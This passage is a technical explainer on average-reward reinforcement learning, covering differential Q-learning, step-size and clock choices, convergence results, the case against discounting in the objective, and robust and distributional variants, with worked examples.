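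To see why, suppose action "up" always earns 1/2 and "down" earns slightly less. A quadratically discounting agent has reason to test for environments that look the same at first but pay 1 forever once the agent has chosen "down" from some step t to step 2t. By step 2t, such a test has taken up half of the agent's life. If the agent runs such tests infinitely often, its average gap can't tend to 0 in the first environment. If it eventually stops, it misses the higher reward in an environment of the second kind. With a fixed horizon, the tests that matter have limited length, so the agent can run them more and more rarely.

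*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proves a stronger guarantee under geometric discounting, in environments that may be random. Its agent predicts its discounted reward over the next H steps and usually chooses the action with the highest prediction, but occasionally picks one at random. For any ε > 0, suitable settings ensure that the agent's gap eventually stays at or below ε, not just on average. This assumes that the agent's hypotheses include the true probabilities of its own returns. The proof uses a fixed H that covers almost all of the remaining weight at every step. No fixed H can do this under quadratic discounting, because at step k the next H steps have only a share H/(k+H) of the remaining weight, which falls toward zero as k grows.

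## How do reinforcement learning methods use these averages?

A learning agent has only the rewards received so far in one run, and its policy keeps changing. Most average-reward methods store a single estimate of the long-run average and correct it a little after every step.

### Estimating an average from one run

The simplest update is

new estimate = old estimate + α(reward − old estimate),

where α is the step size, a number between 0 and 1. With α = 1/n at step n, the estimate is exactly the Cesàro mean Cₙ. For the one-trip robot's rewards 1, 0, 1, it goes from 1 to 1 + (0 − 1)/2 = 1/2 and then to 1/2 + (1 − 1/2)/3 = 2/3.

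With a constant step size α, the latest reward has weight α, the one before it α(1−α), the one before that α(1−α)² and so on. This is an Abel mean with γ = 1−α, except that it counts back from the latest reward. On the robot's stream, the estimate doesn't converge but ends up alternating between 1/(2−α) and (1−α)/(2−α), which are 0.5025 and 0.4975 when α = 0.01. However, old rewards lose their influence, which helps an agent whose early rewards came from worse policies.

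On the doubling-block stream, the estimate with α = 1/n swings between 1/3 and 2/3, like the Cesàro means. With a constant α, it swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1, because late blocks last much longer than the span of recent rewards that determines most of the estimate. At α = 0.01, for example, the estimate is above 0.9999 after the block of 1,024 ones that ends at step 2,047.

Step sizes that shrink at other rates give different results. With α = 1/(n ln n), the estimate is essentially the logarithmic mean, and it tends to 1/2. With α = (ln n)/n, the estimate depends mainly on the most recent steps, which make up a vanishing share of all steps so far, so it again swings between values near 0 and near 1. *On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Wan, Yu and Sutton, 2024) lists 1/n, 1/(n ln n) and (ln n)/n as equally acceptable for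 the algorithms it studies. In a finite MDP, the choice among them doesn't change the limit, because every stationary policy has a long-run average and the estimate converges to it with all three.

### Differential Q-learning

To improve its policy, an agent also has to know which actions lead to better states. *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (2026) credits Schwartz with the basic algorithm for this, R-learning, which compares each reward with an estimate of the average. Schwartz published it in 1993 without a convergence proof. In 2001 Abounadi, Bertsekas and Borkar proved convergence for a related method, RVI Q-learning, which computes its estimate of the average from the values of chosen reference states and actions.

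Wan, Naik and Sutton (2020), in *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, removed the need for reference states. Their algorithm, differential Q-learning, learns two things: a table Q(s, a) with a value for each action a in each state s, and a number R̄, which estimates the best possible long-run average. Suppose the agent takes action A in state S, receives the reward R and arrives in state S′. It first computes the temporal-difference error

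δ = R − R̄ + (the largest Q(S′, a) over all actions a) − Q(S, A).

It then adds αδ to Q(S, A) and ηαδ to R̄, where η is a positive constant. All other entries in the table stay the same.

The error δ is the amount by which the latest step violates the average-reward equation. If the estimates are correct, δ is zero on average for every state and action.

The one-trip robot has one action in each state, so its table has two entries. Both entries and R̄ start at 0, with α = 0.1 and η = 1. The first delivery gives δ = 1, which raises Q(charged) and R̄ to 0.1. The charging step then gives δ = 0 − 0.1 + 0.1 − 0 = 0, so nothing changes. The second delivery gives δ = 1 − 0.1 + 0 − 0.1 = 0.8, which raises both numbers to 0.18. After k cycles, Q(charged) and R̄ both equal (1 − 0.8ᵏ)/2, which tends to 1/2, while Q(flat) stays at 0. R̄ therefore converges to the average reward, and the gap between the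 two table entries converges to the difference in bias, which is also 1/2.

Updating R̄ with the simpler error R − R̄ would make it a running average of the agent's rewards. Exploration lowers that average, because the agent sometimes takes actions it believes to be bad. The temporal-difference error corrects for this because, at the solution, it averages zero for each action, however often the agent tries it. R̄ can therefore approach the best possible average while the agent earns less.

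### When the estimates converge

Wan and colleagues prove that R̄ converges to the best average with probability 1 under five conditions:

- The MDP is communicating, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other.
- The average-reward equation determines the action values up to one added constant.
- Each state-action pair has its own step size, which decreases suitably as the agent updates that pair.
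- The agent updates every pair infinitely often.
- The most frequently updated pair gets at most a bounded multiple of the updates of the least frequently updated one.

The table then converges to a solution of the equation, and the average rewards of the policies that choose the highest-valued actions converge to the best average reward.

The second condition can fail in simple problems. Suppose there are two states, where staying in either one earns 1 and moving to the other earns 0. The best average is 1, but the values of staying in the two states can differ by any amount from −1 to 1. Wan and colleagues proved in 2024 that the table still approaches the set of solutions in such cases, but not that it settles on a single one. Their proof also allows states that the agent eventually leaves for good under every policy.

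The earlier paper defines the average as a plain limit and considers only stationary policies, for which the limit exists. The later paper also compares history-dependent policies, for which the limit may not exist, so it uses the lower average. The choice doesn't affect the optimum in a finite MDP.

In the 2020 paper, Wan and colleagues tested differential Q-learning on a queueing problem with ten servers. Each customer has a priority of 1, 2, 4 or 8, and serving a customer earns a reward equal to that priority. At each step the agent accepts or rejects the customer at the front, knowing the customer's priority and how many servers are free. They ran the algorithm 30 times at each setting, for 80,000 steps per run, with the agent picking a random action 10% of the time. The reward per step typically rose from about 2.2, the reward for accepting everyone, to about 2.6, while the optimum is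 close to 2.7.

Differential Q-learning did well over a wide range of α and η. RVI Q-learning did about as well with a good reference pair, but its results depended heavily on which of the 88 state-action pairs served as the reference. Pairs that come up often under a good policy worked well, while those with all ten servers free, which rarely happens, worked badly.

### One clock or many?

The convergence proof uses a separate step size for each state-action pair, which shrinks with the number of visits to that pair. Researchers call this a local clock. In practice, most people use a global clock, where the step size depends only on the total number of steps. Discounted methods converge with either clock, but for several years nobody knew whether differential methods did too.

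Chen and Nanda (2025), in *From Set Convergence to Pointwise Convergence*, found that the choice between a global clock and local clocks also matters for an even simpler algorithm, ordinary Q-learning with γ set to 1. This algorithm doesn't subtract an average, so its table entries keep growing, and only the differences between them are useful. Once those differences are correct, each visit to a pair raises its entry by the same expected amount, before multiplying by the step size. With a global clock, the entries for pairs the agent visits more often therefore grow faster, and the differences drift away from their correct values. With local clocks, the mean squared error in the differences shrinks roughly like 1/k after k steps, provided that each application of the update rule brings any two tables closer together, where tables that differ only by an added constant count as the same.

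Differential methods don't have this problem, because their errors average zero at the solution. In *Almost Sure Convergence of Differential Temporal Difference Learning*, Blaser, Wang and Zhang (2026) prove that the version that evaluates a fixed policy converges with a global clock if the agent follows that policy and the chain of states is connected and doesn't cycle. If the data come from a different policy, the proof requires extra conditions, including a small enough η.

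*On the Divergence of Differential Temporal Difference Learning without Local Clocks* (Antrobius and Zhang, 2026) showed that some such condition is necessary. Its example has 25 states: a normal state, 23 rare failure states, and a recovery state that follows every failure. All rewards are 0, so the correct average is 0 and all states have equal value. The policy that generates the data spends about 96% of its time in the normal state.

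The algorithm was run with η = 1/275 on both local and global clocks, using step sizes based on 0.45/(10,000 + n)^0.6. With local clocks, it provably converges for every positive η. With a global clock, the estimates oscillated with growing swings, and nine more random seeds gave the same pattern. This happens because an error in the normal state's value spreads to the recovery state and then to the 23 failure states before it has its main effect on R̄. The change in R̄ then pushes the normal state's value back too late and too far.

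In this example, the instability occurs only for η between 1/550 and 3/550, and larger values are safe. The example therefore doesn't suggest that most uses of the algorithm will fail. Antrobius and Zhang also searched for counterexamples at random and found none. They prove that the averaged dynamics are unstable, but it is not yet known whether the algorithm itself diverges with probability 1.

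### Using a discount factor near 1 instead

More commonly, the agent uses ordinary discounted Q-learning with γ close to 1. The error is R + γ maxₐ Q(S′, a) − Q(S, A), and the agent doesn't need to estimate an average.

In a finite MDP, solving the discounted problem gives an average-optimal policy whenever γ is above the Blackwell discount factor. The solution doesn't have to be exact. Dewanto and Gallagher cite a result by Jin and Sidford that, for a suitable γ, a policy whose discounted values are within ε/(3(1−γ)) of the best has an average reward within ε of the best. The required γ depends on ε and on a property of the MDP that the agent usually doesn't know.

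Dewanto and Gallagher ran Q-learning with a range of discount factors γ on GridNav-25, a navigation task that starts again whenever the agent reaches the goal. With discount factors below about 0.83, Q-learning found policies with a lower average reward. With larger ones, it found the best average but took longer. At this threshold, 1/(1−γ) is only about six steps. On three families of tasks, the threshold also changed with the number of states and the size of the rewards, so a value that works for one task may not work for a slightly different one.

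Large discount factors also make the values hard for a neural network to represent, because it has to capture a small difference accurately on top of a large common value. At γ = 0.99, the one-trip robot's two states are worth 50.25 and 49.75, which differ by about 1%. At γ = 0.9999, they are worth 5,000.25 and 4,999.75, which differ by 0.01%. Differential Q-learning stores the average separately, so its table only needs to hold the differences.

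### Does discounting belong in the objective?

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto argue in their textbook that discounting has no role in the objective for continuing tasks with function approximation, and Naik and others developed the argument in 2019. In function approximation, the agent represents its values or policy with a limited number of parameters, as a neural network does, instead of storing a separate entry for every state.

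When the agent uses a table with an entry for every state, a single policy has the highest discounted value from every state. With function approximation, the agent may be unable to represent that policy. Among the policies it can represent, one may be better from some states and another from others, so "maximise the discounted value" doesn't define a goal until we decide how much weight to give each state. In *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026) summarise Naik as concluding that discounted learning in continuing tasks isn't a proper optimisation problem.

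For an agent that runs forever, a natural choice is to weight each state by the share of time the policy spends there. But then γ drops out. If we draw the starting state with these weights, every later state has the same distribution, so the expected reward is the long-run average g at every step. The weighted discounted value is therefore

g + γg + γ²g + ... = g/(1−γ).

This ranks policies by g whatever γ is, even if γ is 0.

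However, γ can change what an agent does. Suppose a robot at its base can choose between a short job, which earns 1 and then 0, and a long job, which earns 0, 0 and then 3. Both jobs end back at the base. Their average rewards per step are 1/2 and 1. At γ = 1/2, always taking the short job is worth 1.33 from the base and always taking the long job is worth 0.86, so a discounting agent takes short jobs. But if we average the discounted values over all the states each policy visits, the long job is worth 2 and the short job is worth 1. The long job is worth less from the base because its reward is two steps away, but the robot spends two thirds of its time closer to that reward.

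The conclusion doesn't hold if states are weighted differently. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters directly, often weight states by the distribution of starting states. Their discounted objective is well defined and depends on γ, but it gives special importance to a start that a never-ending run passes through only once. The argument therefore assumes that early steps shouldn't count for more, and someone who prefers early rewards has no reason to accept it.

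Defenders of discounting usually reply that it has practical advantages. A discounted update shrinks the distance between any two tables of values to at most γ times what it was, so repeating the update always converges. Without discounting, the updates may not converge, even for the one-trip robot. If we start both values at 0 and repeatedly replace each with its reward plus the other's value, the difference between them goes 1, 0, 1, 0, ... and never settles at 1/2. (Moving each value only part of the way to its new value fixes this.) Discounting also reduces the random variation in policy-gradient estimates, though it introduces a systematic error, and its theory doesn't depend on which states can reach which others.

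These are good reasons to discount inside an algorithm, but not to treat the discounted value as the goal. Dewanto and Gallagher note that researchers usually judge discounted learners by their undiscounted total reward. They also cite Petrik and Scherrer, who show that when rewards are rare, a γ below the threshold can improve results because it reduces the approximation error by more than it distorts the goal. γ is then a setting to tune, like the step size.

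*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defends discounting as a matter of rationality by deriving a form of it from seven axioms. The discount factor may depend on the state and action and may sometimes exceed 1, as long as there is discounting in the long run. This last requirement comes from the horizon continuity axiom. Suppose an agent follows policy π for n steps and some other policy after that. As n grows, the utility of this plan must approach the utility of following π forever.

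The long-run average violates the axiom. If π earns 1 at every step and the other policy earns 0, the combined plan has a long-run average of 0 for every n, while π has a long-run average of 1. Anyone who accepts that finite beginnings don't matter will therefore reject the axiom, so the axiom can't settle the dispute.

### Omega-regular goals

Some goals are easier to state as conditions on infinite behaviour than as rewards. A condition is omega-regular if a finite automaton can check it on an infinite sequence of events. One example is "visit the charger infinitely often".

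Kazemi and colleagues translate a class of these goals, called absolute liveness properties, into average reward. No finite stretch of behaviour can make a goal in this class impossible to satisfy. For example, "from some point on, never enter the basement" is in the class, but "never enter the basement" isn't, because one visit breaks it. As with the long-run average, whether such a goal is met doesn't depend on any finite beginning, so these goals suit an agent that learns from a single run and can't start again.

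Their method combines the state of the MDP with the state of the automaton, and rewards the agent so that maximising the average reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the goal. A simple combination may no longer be communicating, because the automaton can enter states it never leaves. They therefore design the rewards and extend the specification so that the combined problem stays communicating, and then run differential Q-learning on it. In experiments, the method reliably found optimal policies without resets, including in cases where earlier methods failed.

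The limit exists because the agent's policy is stationary in the combined MDP, which is finite. The translation also depends on this restriction to stationary policies. An agent that visits the charger only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on satisfies the goal, but its average reward is 0 if each visit earns 1. This cannot happen under a stationary policy in a finite MDP, because any state the agent visits infinitely often takes up a positive share of its time.

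Kazemi and colleagues also let the agent maximise a second average reward among the policies that best satisfy the goal. Here, restricting the agent to stationary policies can prevent it from reaching the best average. Suppose the agent earns 1 at every step except when it visits the charger. A stationary policy must visit the charger with positive frequency, so its average is below 1, though it can be as close to 1 as we like. An agent that counts steps can visit less and less often and reach an average of exactly 1.

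### Learning the distribution of rewards

An agent that earns 1/2 at every step has the same long-run average reward as one that alternates between 1 and 0, but someone who dislikes variation may prefer the first. In *A Differential Perspective on Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Rojas and Lee (2025) therefore have the agent learn the long-run distribution of its per-step reward, whose mean is the long-run average.

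The agent represents the distribution with several quantiles. To estimate the 90% quantile, for example, it raises its estimate by 0.9α when a reward is at least as high as the estimate and lowers it by 0.1α otherwise.

These movements balance when 90% of rewards fall below the estimate. In experiments, the algorithms performed about as well as the corresponding methods that learn only the average.

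Rojas and Lee define their target as the limit of the distribution of the reward at step t as t grows. To ensure that this limit exists, they assume that the chain of states has a single group that the agent can't leave, but this isn't quite enough. The one-trip robot meets the assumption, yet its probability of earning 1 alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Either the chain must also not cycle, or the definition should use the Cesàro average of the probabilities, which always exists in a finite chain and gives the robot a probability of 1/2 for each reward. The Cesàro average fits the algorithm better because the algorithm's estimates depend on how often each reward occurs over many steps.

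### Robust average reward

*Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Wang, Velasquez and colleagues, 2023) defines the worst-case average of a robust MDP with a plain limit. That limit may not exist, because the adversary may change the transition probabilities at every step. Suppose one state gives reward 1, another gives reward 0, and the adversary can set the probability of moving to the first state anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. If the adversary alternates between 0.1 and 0.9 in blocks of steps that double in length, the average expected reward swings between about 0.37 and 0.63 forever.

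The gap in the definition matters little here, because an adversary trying to hurt the agent will always choose 0.1, which makes the average 0.1.

Wang and colleagues assume that the sets of probabilities are closed and that, under every policy and every choice of probabilities, the chain has only one group of states that the agent can't leave once it enters. They prove that the Abel means then converge to the average uniformly over all policies and choices, so the worst-case Abel means converge to the worst-case average. For γ close enough to 1, every policy that is optimal for the robust discounted problem is also optimal for the robust average. The optimal discounted policy may keep changing as γ rises, but only among policies with the best robust average. One of their algorithms uses this result by gradually raising γ as it updates the values.

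Wang and Si avoid assuming that a limit exists by defining a lower and an upper robust average. These have the same optimal value whenever the robust average-reward equation has a solution. Wang and Si show that a solution exists if the sets of available choices are closed and the adversary can move between states whatever stationary policy the agent uses, apart from states that the process eventually leaves for good. A solution also exists if the sets are closed and convex and the agent can move between states in this way whatever fixed probabilities the adversary picks.

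The solution gives the agent's best guarantee against an adversary that can react to the past. If the adversary must fix its probabilities at the start, an agent that learns from experience may be able to guarantee more. When both sides can move freely between states, Wang and Si show that the best guarantee comes from a second equation, in which the adversary chooses first and the agent responds. A stationary policy is optimal for the agent only if the two equations give the same average.
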